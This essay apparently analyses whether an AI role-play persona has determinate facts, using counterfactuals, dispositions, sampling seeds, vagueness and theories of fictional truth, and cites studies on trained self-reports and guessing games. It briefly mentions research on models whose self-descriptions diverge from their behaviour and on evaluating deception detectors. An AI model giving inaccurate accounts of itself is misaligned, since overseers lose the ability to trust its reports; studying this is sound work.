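Training can also install a specific answer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where models get their standard denial of being conscious. The denial was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training but common in the example conversations used later. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the trained models mostly stopped describing themselves this way. These models were very small, but Šekrst cites a study by DeTure that found stable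 denials across 115 models from more than 25 providers.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model rejected a description of itself as deferential. But for the nine models the paper examines more closely, self-descriptions generally didn't match human raters' judgments, except on wordiness.

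### Agreement and the three readings

Training helps fix the character of a default assistant, so "The assistant denies being conscious" may be close to supertrue of it. Whether the assistant is conscious is a separate question. Šekrst argues that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation, since neither has been shown to depend on whether the assistant is conscious.

For a character like Nora, training can make the samples agree without settling anything about her. Suppose the developer trains her model further, without changing her prompt, and the weights of A, B and C become 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The weight of "Nora had an accordion" drops from 0.64 to 0.10. On the first reading, whether she had one is still indeterminate, because A and C suit her as well as before. With a threshold of 0.9, it is now true that she had no accordion. On the third reading, she may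 have gained a firm disposition to say that she had only a brother, but that could be the model's stock answer for any character with a similar prompt.

The story experiments suggest that invented details often fall well short of such agreement. Even Elias, the most common name for the lighthouse keeper, appears in only about a quarter of the stories, so it would not count as the keeper's name under any threshold above one half.

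A partial check for stock answers is to change details in the description that shouldn't affect the answer. If Nora's brother is called Elias whether she is a retired engineer, a dentist or a beekeeper, the name probably comes from the model's training and has little to do with Nora.

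## What the persona would have said if asked

These experiments could only record answers to questions somebody asked, and most questions about a persona never come up. If no user asks Nora who or what was in her childhood room, her conversations may mention neither a brother nor an accordion, but she would presumably have said something if a user had asked. On the third reading, we look for her traits in facts about what she would have said.

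### A tendency and a definite answer

A model's parameters and sampling settings fix a probability for every reply to every context, including contexts that nobody will ever type. Two long numbers have a product even if nobody multiplies them, and in the same way it is already a fact, before anyone asks Nora, that the question would give the accordion a probability of 0.64. (This again leaves out refusals and errors.)

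Philosophers call a standing tendency of this kind a *disposition*. A wine glass is disposed to break even if it never leaves the cupboard. On the simplest account, this means that the glass would break if someone dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes this account as the historical starting point for work on dispositions. Dispositions also come in degrees. In an example from *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024), a thin glass is more fragile than a sturdy vase.

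Two claims about Nora have this form, and they are easy to confuse:

- If a user had asked, there would have been a 0.64 chance that she claimed an accordion.
- If a user had asked, she would have claimed an accordion.

The first describes a *chancy* disposition. It is true and has an exact value, and anyone can test it by sampling. But it gives only the probability of an answer, so it doesn't settle whether she had an accordion. The second describes a *sure* disposition, which would give us a yes, but nothing in Nora's table supports it.

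### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave an early formal definition of a model's traits that uses only its behaviour. A *trait measure* is a function that scores a list of contexts and replies, for example by the percentage of truthful answers. A *trait* is a particular score. A model exhibits a trait more consistently the closer its scores stay to that value, which the paper measures by the average squared distance. A *character* is a collection of traits.

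Suppose we score each of Nora's replies as 1 if she claims an accordion and 0 if she doesn't. The average squared distance from 1 is 0.36, so she is a poor example of someone who claims an accordion. She is an even worse example of someone who doesn't, because the average squared distance from 0 is 0.64. But if the score is the share of 100 replies in which she claims an accordion, it is usually close to 0.64, and the average squared distance from that value is only 0.0023. On this definition, "claims an accordion 64% of the time" is a very consistent trait of Nora's, but "claims an accordion" is not.

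Ward and colleagues also ask whether a trait lasts through a conversation. A *stationary* trait has the same distribution of scores throughout, and a *reflective* trait mirrors the model's earlier behaviour. GPT-4 became less truthful as they added more untruthful answers to the context, but the other, weaker models didn't. Nora's claim about the accordion is presumably reflective too, since she will probably keep mentioning it once she has done so.

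All of those models are now old. The tests of belief and intention also ran at temperature 0, so they didn't measure how much resampling changes the answers. Later work has examined whether a model's dispositions fit together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single underlying belief could predict a model's different outputs. The predictions were poor for early models but good for highly capable ones, at least in one-off decision problems. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends inferring "latent dispositions" from behaviour across many prompts and contexts, and warns against reading too much into single outputs.

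None of this turns a chancy disposition into a sure one. A very capable model can have a perfectly stable 0.64.

### One of two "would" claims

Perhaps there is a sure answer that the table doesn't show. The usual argument for this starts from *conditional excluded middle*. Applied to Nora, the principle is that either she would have claimed an accordion if a user had asked, or she would not have claimed one if a user had asked. In symbols, with > for "if … were the case, … would be", it is (A > C) ∨ (A > ¬C). If one half has to be true, Nora has a sure disposition, even if nobody knows which.

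Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle and David Lewis rejected it. Both evaluate "if A were the case, C would be" by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. Stalnaker assumes there is exactly one such world, and C is either true or false there, so one of the principle's two conditionals is always true. Lewis allows ties and, roughly, requires C to be true in all the closest worlds. The worlds in which a user asks Nora and gets different answers differ only in how the random draws came out, so they seem equally close. On Lewis's view, it is then false that she would have claimed an accordion and also false that she wouldn't have.

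The standard example, from W. V. Quine, asks whether the French composer Bizet would have been Italian if he and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. It seems wrong to say either that he would have been or that he wouldn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains, Stalnaker handles such ties with supervaluation, so "either he would have been Italian or he wouldn't have been" is true, but each half is indeterminate.

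This makes "Nora would have claimed an accordion" indeterminate, as "Nora had an accordion" was on the first reading. Appealing to dispositions therefore doesn't avoid indeterminacy unless we can explain why one of the tied worlds is special.

The best evidence for conditional excluded middle comes from how people assign probabilities. In *Talking About Worlds* (Mandelkern, 2018), Mark holds a fair coin and doesn't flip it. Most people say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if he had flipped it. If the coin favours heads by two to one, the natural answers are 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails. The two probabilities always add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the two conditionals is true. For Nora, they would be 0.64 and 0.36.

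Mandelkern considers the reply that people are judging a different sentence, about the chance of heads, but finds it implausible because the question was whether the original claim was true. That seems a fair answer for the coin. But the chancy disposition already explains why 0.64 is a sensible number to give for Nora, and the number would be the same whether or not there was a hidden "yes" or "no".

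### Does a chance of "no" make "would" false?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary claims about what would have happened are false. In *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Kocurek reconstructs the argument from two principles. The first is that if something would have had some chance of happening, it *could* have happened. The second is that "it would have happened" and "it could have failed to happen" can't both be true. Together they imply that a claim about what would have happened is false if there would have been any chance of it not happening. For example, according to quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that if you jumped, you wouldn't come down, so by this argument it is false that you would come down if you jumped.

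The argument applies to personas even without quantum mechanics. The softmax gives every token some probability, so there is always a chance of a bizarre reply unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. If the argument is right, then it is false that Nora would have given her name as Nora if asked, even though her prompt states her name.

Requiring only a high chance fails in the same way as the threshold rule did for Nora's birthday. In Kocurek's version, the rule implies that a coin with a 0.9999 chance of heads would land heads on every one of a billion flips.

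Kocurek shows that Hájek's two principles cause trouble of their own. Suppose we also accept, as the argument seems to require, that "she claims an accordion" contradicts "there is a chance that she doesn't". Then:

1. If a user had asked, there would have been a chance that Nora claimed an accordion, so she could have claimed one.
2. Whenever she claims one, the chance that she doesn't is zero, because anything else would be a contradiction.
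3. So if a user had asked, the chance of her not claiming one could have been zero.
4. This clashes with the fact that the chance would have been 0.36.

The argument therefore rules out Nora's chancy disposition as well as her sure one. Dropping step 2 doesn't help, because it follows from the two principles. Under the supposition that she claims an accordion although there is a chance that she doesn't, she would claim one and could also fail to, so the two principles make the supposition contradictory.

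Kocurek concludes that a chance that things would have gone otherwise makes a "would" claim *unsettled* rather than false. The same is true of claims about the future. "Nora's next reply will mention an accordion" is unsettled before she replies, but that doesn't make it false.

Hájek himself has pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that events eventually settle a claim about the future, but a coin that nobody flips never lands. A user can return to a saved conversation with a persona and ask the question after all, but this only produces more samples from the same distribution. If the user does so ten times, about six of the replies will include an accordion and four won't, and there is no more reason to count one of them than another as what she would have said the first time.

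### Brute facts about what would have happened

A bolder response is that there is a fact about what would have happened, and that no other fact makes it true. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, calls such facts *counterfacts*. He discusses Stalnaker's story in which someone runs off with a fair coin before anyone tosses it, and Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about how it would have landed. Most people feel that neither is right, but Stefánsson says that one of them is, although neither has any evidence for his view.

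His formal theory describes a possibility as a pair of worlds, one for what actually happens and another for what would have happened under some supposition. In the simplest case for Nora, there are three pairs:

| What actually happens | What would have happened if a user had asked |
|---|---|
| nobody asks | she says A |
| nobody asks | she says B |
| nobody asks | she says C |

The left column is the same in every row, including every parameter of the model, and only the counterfact differs. Stefánsson accepts that allowing this means giving up *Humean supervenience*, the thesis that everything true depends on ordinary facts about what is actually the case. He thinks the thesis is worth giving up, because if we keep it, it may not be true that a plate would have fallen if someone had dropped it.

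Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, calls philosophers with views like this "ultra-realists" and finds it hard to see what could make one answer right. He opens with an old joke in which a boy on a date learns that the girl has no sister and doesn't like potato pancakes, then asks whether a sister would have liked them. The joke works because people assume there is no answer.

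The case for counterfacts is weaker for Nora than for the plate. Almost everyone believes that the plate would have fallen, and the theory lets us keep that belief, but nobody has a comparable belief about what Nora would have said. The theory would also imply a separate brute fact about her for every unasked question, and for every way of wording it.

### The random seed

We may not need counterfacts for a language model, because its randomness usually isn't truly random. The program calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If we fix the seed, the software, the hardware and the exact request, only one reply is possible. So it seems that Nora would have said one definite thing.

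In practice, many conditions have to stay fixed for a sampled reply to come out the same. The rounding differences that can change a reply at temperature 0 affect sampled replies too, and *CoRun* (2026) notes that the random number a request receives can also depend on its position in the server's batch.

"If a user had asked" is also vague. It doesn't specify when the user asks or in what words, and a service that picks a new seed for each request would have used a different seed a second later.

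But suppose all of this is fixed. Is the result a fact about Nora, or only about the machine?

Suppose the program draws a number *r* between 0 and 1 and lays the completions end to end along that range, each taking up as much space as its weight. A runs from 0 to 0.30, B from 0.30 to 0.66, and C from 0.66 to 1. If the seed gives *r* = 0.50, Nora says B and has no accordion. If the developers had listed the completions in the order C, A, B, then C would run from 0 to 0.34 and A from 0.34 to 0.64, so the same number would give A, and Nora would have an accordion. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so this fact about Nora's childhood would depend on the order of the list.

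Other samplers differ more. The *Gumbel-max* method draws a separate random number for each token from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. It produces every token exactly as often as the first method, but the same seed may lead to a different reply. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out more generally that a model's probabilities don't specify how the program samples from them. Two systems can have the same probabilities, even after any intervention, and still differ in what they would have produced in a particular case.

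Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that reuses the random noise from an earlier reply after someone changes a word in it. They used it to ask how a story about Captain Lyra would have gone if her name had been Maeve. Across 2,000 prompts, text regenerated with the old noise was closer to the original than text regenerated with new noise. Reusing the seed alone isn't enough, because if the input's length changes, the random numbers no longer line up with the same token positions.

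Whether the noise *should* stay the same is an old puzzle. You decline a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Would you have won if you had taken the bet? Some philosophers keep the result of the toss fixed and say yes, while others say the toss could have gone differently. Rieger thinks there is no way to settle the question.

Keeping the noise fixed has a worse problem for Nora. Suppose two users start from the same point with the same *r*, and one asks "Did you have an accordion?" while the other asks "Was your room free of accordions?" Suppose also that her weights carry over exactly, so that "Yes" has a weight of 0.64 for the first question and 0.36 for the second, and that the program lists "Yes" before "No".

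| Value of *r* | "Did you have an accordion?" | "Was your room free of accordions?" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.36 | Yes | Yes | contradiction |
| 0.36 to 0.64 | Yes | No | accordion both times |
| above 0.64 | No | No | contradiction |

With the seed fixed, Nora contradicts herself for 72% of the possible values of *r*, compared with 46% of the time with independent draws. The Gumbel-max method gives the same 72% if it reuses the noise for each word. The noise is tied to words like "Yes" and "No", regardless of what they mean in context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) similarly observes that counterfactuals built this way always raise the probability of the token the model actually produced.

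So the seed makes the whole machine certain to answer one way, but it would be strange to credit that disposition to Nora. The hidden note in the game of twenty questions does settle the object, even though the user can't see it, because it contains the word "teapot" and the model reads it. The seed is different because it contains nothing about accordions and the model never receives it as input. A person's answer may likewise depend on noise in the brain, but we would hardly call the answer part of her character if the noise could easily have gone the other way.

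### When asking changes the answer

Even a sure disposition may not match what happens when someone tests it. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) describes an objection by the philosopher C. B. Martin to the simple account of dispositions. In his example, a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever something touches it. Current would flow if you touched the wire, but the wire isn't live until you do. Philosophers call such a device a *fink*.

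A leading question can work like a fink, creating or removing the tendency it is meant to test. If a user says, "Tell me about your old accordion," Nora will almost certainly describe one, but the question may have created her tendency to do so. "You didn't have one of those dreadful accordions, did you?" may remove that tendency. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

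Asking changes the persona's tendencies, because the question becomes part of the context, but it doesn't change the *model's* dispositions. The model's parameters stay the same, and it already had a distribution over answers to that exact question. We could avoid finks by including the wording in each disposition, as in "disposed to claim an accordion when a user asks *this*". But Nora would then have a different disposition for every wording, and she might be disposed to claim an accordion under some wordings and not others.

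A disposition can also be present but hidden. A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if you drop the box. Philosophers call the foam a *mask*. If an operator's software blocks every reply that mentions childhood, Nora's users will never hear about the accordion, but her tendency to claim one is still 0.64. An instruction in the prompt to keep quiet about her childhood is probably a mask too, but this case is less clear because the instruction is part of what makes her this persona, and she may now be someone who doesn't like to talk about her past.

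A persona can also answer as if it had a trait it lacks. In one of Lewis's examples, a styrofoam cup isn't fragile, but it breaks whenever anyone strikes it because someone who hates styrofoam tears it apart. Similarly, the tendency to agree with everything, which Meyer and colleagues measured in questionnaires, can make a persona seem to have a trait. If asked whether it owns an accordion, a harp or a pet crocodile, a persona with this tendency will say yes each time, as it would to any other question.

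### From saying it to its being true

Suppose we solved all these problems and found that Nora would certainly have claimed an accordion. Would she have had one?

It seems that Nora would at most have *believed* she had an accordion. Ward and colleagues adopt a test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by which a model believes something, as far as its behaviour goes, if it consistently says so when asked directly. Other philosophers require more than consistent answers. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Ruth Barcan Marcus, for whom a believer is disposed to *act* as if the belief were true, given her desires and circumstances. By that standard, if Nora believed she had an accordion, she would also know where she kept it and might want to buy sheet music for it.

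This wider test is better because it can detect an empty "yes". But a belief about the past can be false, however well it fits with everything else a person does. Nora might sincerely remember an accordion that belonged to the neighbours. To infer the accordion from her belief, we must also assume that she is right about her childhood. That assumption is usually sensible in fiction, but it comes from how we read stories about people, not from her dispositions.

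Some traits don't have this gap. Having a dry manner is mostly a tendency to make dry remarks, so if Nora would make them in most conversations, she has a dry manner even on a day when nobody talks to her. The same is true of being patient or talkative. A probabilistic tendency is enough for these traits, since a talkative person can be quiet now and then. The third reading therefore works well for Nora's manner and temperament, but badly for what was in her room.

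Even then, the disposition may not be entirely Nora's. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona prompts, including a Taoist and a utilitarian, and scored the values each combination showed. The prompt explained 79% of the variation in the scores, and the underlying model explained the other 21%. If Nora is patient, some of that patience may come from the model and would also appear when the same model plays a dentist or a beekeeper.

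## Hidden facts or real indeterminacy

Nora's dry remarks may be enough to give her a dry sense of humor, but no tendency to mention an accordion can make it true that there is one in her room. If there was an answer to whether she had one there before anyone asked, it has to be a fact that her tendencies don't reveal. The best-known theory of such facts is about vague words, but a newer one about fictional characters fits Nora better.

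### Boundaries nobody can find

According to *epistemicism*, a person stops being a child on one exact day, although nobody can know which. Timothy Williamson defended this view in his 1994 book *Vagueness*. Its central claim, summarised in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, is that a vague sentence about a borderline case is true or false, but we can't know which. The view keeps classical logic, bivalence and the principle that "p" is true if and only if p, so Williamson's objection to supertruth doesn't apply to it.

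Williamson explains our ignorance of where a vague term's boundary lies with *margins for error*. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, if you know that someone *n* days old is a child, then someone *n* + 1 days old must be a child too. Suppose childhood ends after day 5,000 (an invented number). If you believe that a person of 5,000 days is a child, you are right, but you would have believed the same about a person of 5,001 days and been wrong. You were right only by luck, so you didn't know it. The same would happen wherever the boundary was, so nobody can find it.

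This applies to the reply in which Nora had a concertina. If Williamson is right, that reply either belongs to C or it doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. But margins for error don't explain why we can't know whether Nora had an accordion. In A and C she has what is clearly an accordion, and in B she has none, so none of these is a borderline case.

Many philosophers find hidden boundaries hard to believe in. The encyclopedia reports Nicholas Smith's view that we can't even *guess* that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field's that a rational man can't fear he has just become old. A lack of evidence wouldn't explain this, because guessing and fearing don't require evidence. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* contrasts two questions we don't want to answer with yes or no: whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy, and whether a glass that is two-thirds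 full is "pretty full". Someone who knew all the relevant facts could answer the first but would still hesitate over the second. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, grants that epistemicism's defenders are resourceful, but thinks philosophers should keep working towards a coherent account of real indeterminacy.

The encyclopedia also gives a reply for the epistemicist. If you bet against every possible threshold for old age, you must lose one of the bets, so you should give each threshold some small probability. The same reasoning applies to bets against A, B and C. But it assumes that one of the bets must lose, which the critics deny.

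### The coin in *JAG*

Blumberg and Holguín base their theory on the fact that people wonder about open questions in fiction. In the last episode of *JAG*, the engaged couple Mac and Harm have jobs in different countries. One of them must resign, and their friend Bud tosses a fair coin to decide who. The series ends with the coin in mid-air. Blumberg and Holguín assume that the show's writers never had a view about how it landed.

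If you know all this, they think some of the following would sound fine coming from you and some wouldn't:

| What you might say | Sounds fine? |
|---|---|
| "I know whether the coin landed heads." | no |
| "I'm sure it landed heads." | no |
| "It's 50% likely that it landed heads." | yes |
| "I wonder whether it landed heads." | yes |
| "I hope it landed heads." | yes |
| "I wish it had landed heads." | no |

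The last one fails because people wish for things they are sure didn't happen. "I think it landed heads" also sounds wrong, since you have no reason to favour heads. It would sound fine if the coin were biased two to one towards heads.

Now suppose, as Lewis proposed, that a claim is true in a story only if it holds in every world that fits what the story settles. "The coin landed heads" fails in some of those worlds, so it isn't true in *JAG*, and you know this because you know the show left the result open. You therefore know whether the coin landed heads (it didn't). Your credence in heads should be 0, you have nothing to wonder about or hope for, and you can sensibly wish it had landed heads. Lewis's proposal therefore gets five of the six verdicts wrong.

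Blumberg and Holguín object to the natural response that the claim has no truth value. They compare the claim with "The King of France is happy", which many philosophers think has no truth value because France has no king. You can't know whether he is happy, wonder whether he is, or give it a 50% chance. If a truth-value gap rules out all these attitudes, it also rules out wondering about Bud's coin. If it rules out only some of them, we need to explain why the king's case is different, and they think any such restriction would be ad hoc.

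They add that if you know a claim is neither true nor false, you know whether it is true, because you know it isn't. So you should be able to say, "I know whether it's true that the coin landed heads, but I don't know whether it landed heads," which sounds absurd.

This is a good objection to the view that truth is supertruth. It doesn't seem to affect Smith's plurivaluationism, which doesn't make that claim. "I know the show doesn't settle whether the coin landed heads, and I don't know whether it did" sounds fine. But a plurivaluationist still has to explain what the 50% is about.

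### One world for each story

Blumberg and Holguín conclude that every story has exactly one world, which settles every question about the story. On their view, Holmes has an exact number of hairs and Bud's coin landed either heads or tails, but we can't know the number or how the coin landed.

The argument depends on treating "It isn't true in *JAG* that the coin landed heads" as equivalent to "In *JAG*, the coin didn't land heads". Suppose *JAG* had two worlds, one with heads and one with tails. Heads doesn't hold in both, so it isn't true in *JAG* that the coin landed heads. By the equivalence, it is then true in *JAG* that the coin didn't land heads. That would have to hold in both worlds, but the coin landed heads in one of them, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to any two worlds that differ about anything, so *JAG* can have only one world.

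As further support, they point out that "Every character in *The Breakfast Club* failed the test" and "No character in *The Breakfast Club* passed the test" seem to mean the same thing. A single world explains this, but supervaluation can too if we check each whole sentence in every world. The two sentences are true in the same worlds.

Many worlds fit a story's text equally well, but in their account only one is the world of the story. A claim is true in a story, they argue, if it would have been true had everything the story settles really happened. They compare Bud's coin with Flippy, a fair coin that nobody ever flipped, and find that the attitudes that sound right or wrong about Bud's coin also do so about how Flippy would have landed. They explain both cases with Stalnaker's assumption that "would" concerns exactly one world. If several worlds are equally similar to ours, which one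 is selected is arbitrary, and nobody can know which it is because no ordinary evidence bears on it.

Stalnaker treated such ties as a kind of vagueness. Blumberg and Holguín think that doesn't work here, because people talk about vague cases differently. In their view, if George is borderline bald, it is wrong to wonder whether he is bald or to give it a 50% chance, though they note that not everyone agrees. "Yes and no" is a reasonable answer to whether George is bald, but a bizarre one to whether Holmes has an even number of hairs.

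Blumberg and Holguín don't say whether the indeterminacy is only in our knowledge or in the world itself, so their view isn't just Williamson's theory applied to novels. It seems compatible with the view in *Future Contingency and Classical Indeterminism* that one answer is true but it is indeterminate which.

### Nora's hidden room

If they are right about characters in general, exactly one of A, B and C is Nora's. Her users can wonder which one it is, and hope for a particular one, but they can't know.

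It is less clear how confident they should be. The 50% for Bud's coin comes from the story, which includes a fair coin, but 0.64 appears nowhere in Nora's prompt. If we ask what would have been true if the prompt had described a real engineer, we should presumably look at real childhoods. Far more children share a room with a brother than with an accordion, so B should get most of the credence and the accordion much less than 0.64.

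If users do treat the model's weights as their own probabilities, a milder form of the earlier contradiction returns. Blumberg and Holguín allow you to "think" anything you find more likely than not, so a user could think that Nora had a brother, that she had an accordion, and that she didn't have both. But these are only opinions about a hidden fact, and one of them can be wrong without making Nora inconsistent.

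The regenerated replies are harder to deal with. Alward (2017), in *Cliffhangers and Sequels*, argues that if a story ends on a cliffhanger and no sequel appears, the author's intentions determine what happens next. He starts from the fact that a sequel by the original author would resolve the story in one way. Neither point helps with Nora, because the prompt's writer had no intentions about the room, and the model can produce both "Only an accordion" and "Just my brother" from the same context, a minute apart, with no reason to treat one rather than the other as the sequel.

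If Nora has one hidden completion for all her conversations, most of her admissible replies about her own bedroom are wrong: 70% if the completion agrees with A, 64% if it agrees with B, and 66% if it agrees with C. She would usually be mistaken about her childhood, with no sign of lying or a bad memory. This is hard to accept, because what a character says about her own life is normally our best evidence about it.

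### A world for each branch

Blumberg and Holguín's discussion of stories that change suggests a better answer. Vince Gilligan, who created *Breaking Bad*, planned to kill off Jesse Pinkman near the end of the first season but changed his mind during filming. Blumberg and Holguín say this could be described either as two versions of the series, each with its own world, or as one series whose world changes over time. Similarly, each branch of Nora's conversation could have its own world, with an accordion in one and only a brother in the other, and both replies would then be true.

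This keeps the replies true, but the original hidden fact has no effect on them. Suppose it was B before the user asked, and the reply is "Only an accordion." The world of the conversation now has an accordion in it, although the prompt hasn't changed. If the hidden fact had been C, the same reply would have been just as probable. It's hard to see why we should believe in a fact about Nora's childhood that doesn't affect her answers and changes whenever one conflicts with it.

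### The thin red line

In Thomason's tree of possible futures, several histories pass through the moment before Nora replies. Another option is to mark one of them as the history that will actually happen, which some philosophers call the *thin red line*. Borghini and Torrengo, in *The Metaphysics of the Thin Red Line*, compare the rules for truth with and without it. Without the line, a prediction that comes true on only some branches is indeterminate. With the line, it is true if it comes true on the marked branch and false otherwise. "Nora's next reply will mention an accordion" is then already true or false, though nobody knows which.

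Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green objected in 1994 that marking one branch as actual requires a "mysterious realm of facts", because everything physical, chemical, biological and psychological at the present moment could be the same whichever branch was marked. They also argued that an indeterministic world has no single "actual" history to mark, because the present moment belongs to many histories.

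Borghini and Torrengo reply that the marked branch is no more real or actual than the others. They say we can tell it apart only when we consider matters from a later time, and that our present ignorance of it doesn't mean there is no fact. They admit that their truth rule has trouble with what would have happened on other branches, but suggest that possible worlds could help. Iacona (2014), in *Ockhamism without Thin Red Lines*, thinks we can hold that claims about the future are true or false without marking a branch in the formal theory.

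Even if the line exists, it doesn't determine which Nora is the real one, because branches of a chat aren't branches of time. If a user gets "Only an accordion" at 3:02, presses the button again and gets "Just my brother" at 3:03, both replies are events in the one actual history. The line can make it true in advance that the first reply will mention an accordion and the second won't, but that doesn't make either reply the correct account of her childhood. If nobody ever asks, the line contains no answer, and what she would have said is a question about histories that didn't happen.

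### What would make it true?

The same objection applies more seriously to Nora's hidden room, because a prediction gets support from events once they happen, but no later event will reveal what was in her room before anyone asked.

Blumberg and Holguín trace Lewis's word "absurd" to two ideas. The first is that nothing in the Holmes stories or in Conan Doyle's mind could settle how many hairs Holmes has. The second is that a claim can't be true in the stories unless something in the stories or in Conan Doyle's mind settles it. They accept the first and reject the second. They would rather accept facts whose grounds are almost entirely arbitrary than say that everyone who wonders about Bud's coin is confused. Stefánsson accepts a similar drawback for his brute facts about what would have happened.

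*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* has an example where the belief that there are hidden facts everywhere seems especially hard to accept. A foreign community uses the symbols / and \ for the two square roots of −1, which we call *i* and −*i*. Which of their symbols means *i*? The two numbers have exactly the same structure, so no mathematical fact could determine which translation is right, and there seems to be no right answer. Someone who believes in hidden facts everywhere would have to say that one translation is correct anyway.

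B is the most probable of Nora's completions. If the probabilities determined the hidden fact about which completion is hers, it wouldn't be hidden, because anyone with enough samples could find it, and we would be back to taking the most probable completion as hers. If they don't determine it, it is hard to name anything else that could, because the model's parameters, the prompt and the sampling settings are the same whichever completion we suppose is hers.

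A prompt's writer could explicitly rule out a hidden fact. Blumberg and Holguín imagine a novel about a cube that is neither scarlet nor not scarlet. They doubt that most authors would mean this literally, but they might restrict their principle to stories without such gaps if one did. A prompt's writer could likewise state that there is no truth about what was in Nora's room until she mentions it. Her replies might not change, but even a defender of the theory might then say that there was no longer a hidden fact.

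### Wondering without a hidden fact

The attitudes in the table remain the best reason to believe in hidden facts. In *The Cognitive Role of Fictionality*, Williams and Woodward (2021) offer a way to explain several of these attitudes without hidden facts. They think many stories are incomplete, with no fact about whatever a story leaves open, and that readers can still be uncertain about it.

They suggest that imagining comes in degrees, as belief does. Your *imaginative confidence* in a claim should match its probability given what is true in the story. In their example, two films end with a villain rolling a die. The hero dies if it lands on six, but the screen fades to black before it lands. In *Fair* the die is fair, and in *Bias* it lands on six half the time. Your imaginative confidence that the hero dies should be 1/6 for *Fair* and 1/2 for *Bias*. You can be certain that neither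 film settles his fate and still worry about him more in *Bias*.

This would explain the 50% for Bud's coin and why people wonder about it. We could probably extend this explanation to "I don't know whether it landed heads", if people say that from within the story. Outside the story, they know there is nothing more to find out.

Blumberg and Holguín could answer that nobody is reading a story about Flippy, yet people have the same attitudes to how the coin would have landed. This is a fair point, and Williams and Woodward's theory would need to cover imagined coin tosses as well as fiction. In *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, Williams (2008) had already considered a similar idea, which treats opinions about unsettled future events as beliefs within a fiction, and thought it faced major obstacles. The fictional approach seems more natural for Nora, since people who use role-play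 chatbots are already imagining someone.

Williams and Woodward also discuss what readers may add to a story. A reader may picture Moriarty with blue eyes, although the stories don't give his eye colour. But a viewer of *Blade Runner* who simply decides that Deckard is a replicant has, in their view, missed the point of the film. To allow for additions like Moriarty's blue eyes, they draw on Kendall Walton's idea that people play games of make-believe with a story. A claim is true in the story if it is true in every game the story authorises, but a particular game can include more.

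This fits regenerated replies well. One user's game with Nora includes an accordion and another's doesn't, because they got different replies. Both games are legitimate, and neither user has discovered a hidden fact about Nora or made a mistake about her. We can explain the difference without assuming a hidden fact from before the question or a new world for each branch.

The account still doesn't provide the right number. Before Nora replies, imaginative confidence in the accordion should match its probability given her prompt, which may differ from the 0.64 the model produces.

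### Could anything decide between them?

More sampling won't help us decide whether there is a hidden fact. On both views, we should expect 64% of admissible replies to include an accordion, because nobody claims that the hidden fact influences the model.

The evidence for hidden facts comes from what sounds right to say, so a survey might be more useful. Researchers could show people two of Nora's replies from the same context and ask whether she had an accordion. "In one chat yes, in the other no" seems a good answer, whereas "yes and no" is a bizarre answer to a question about Holmes's hairs. If most people agreed, that would count against a single hidden fact for all of Nora's conversations, but not against a separate world for each branch.

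In the meantime, the two views give users different advice about Nora before she answers:

| | One hidden answer | No answer yet |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing whether she had an accordion | impossible | there is only the fact that her prompt leaves it open |
| Guessing | right or wrong, but nobody can check | sensible as a guess about her next reply |
| Wondering | about an unknown fact | as part of imagining her life |
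| Two users who get different replies | at least one got a false reply, unless each branch has its own world | both replies can stand |

On either view, someone should report that Nora's prompt leaves open whether she had an accordion, and that 64% of her admissible replies include one. Saying that she had one, or that she didn't, goes beyond the evidence.

Real indeterminacy seems the better account of Nora. The case for a hidden fact depends mostly on how people talk about stories, and imaginative confidence explains much of that talk while assuming less. The case would be much stronger if the network had already selected and stored an answer before replying. That would be an ordinary fact about a machine, and researchers could look for it.

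## Experiments on whether a model settles an answer before giving it

A person who agrees to think of a number usually has one in mind before anyone asks about it. If a language model likewise settled the details of Nora's childhood room before being asked, there would be a stored answer for researchers to find. They have mostly looked for stored answers in guessing games, where one player has to pick something and keep it secret.

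### A number from one to ten

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a scripted reply confirming that the model had chosen a number, they asked whether it was one particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate trials.

An honest player with a number in mind would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions. Over many games, the ten "yes" rates should therefore add up to 1, even if the player favours some numbers. For seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sum was exactly 0, because they never said yes. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest sum, 1.195, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085. (All 17 models are old by now.)

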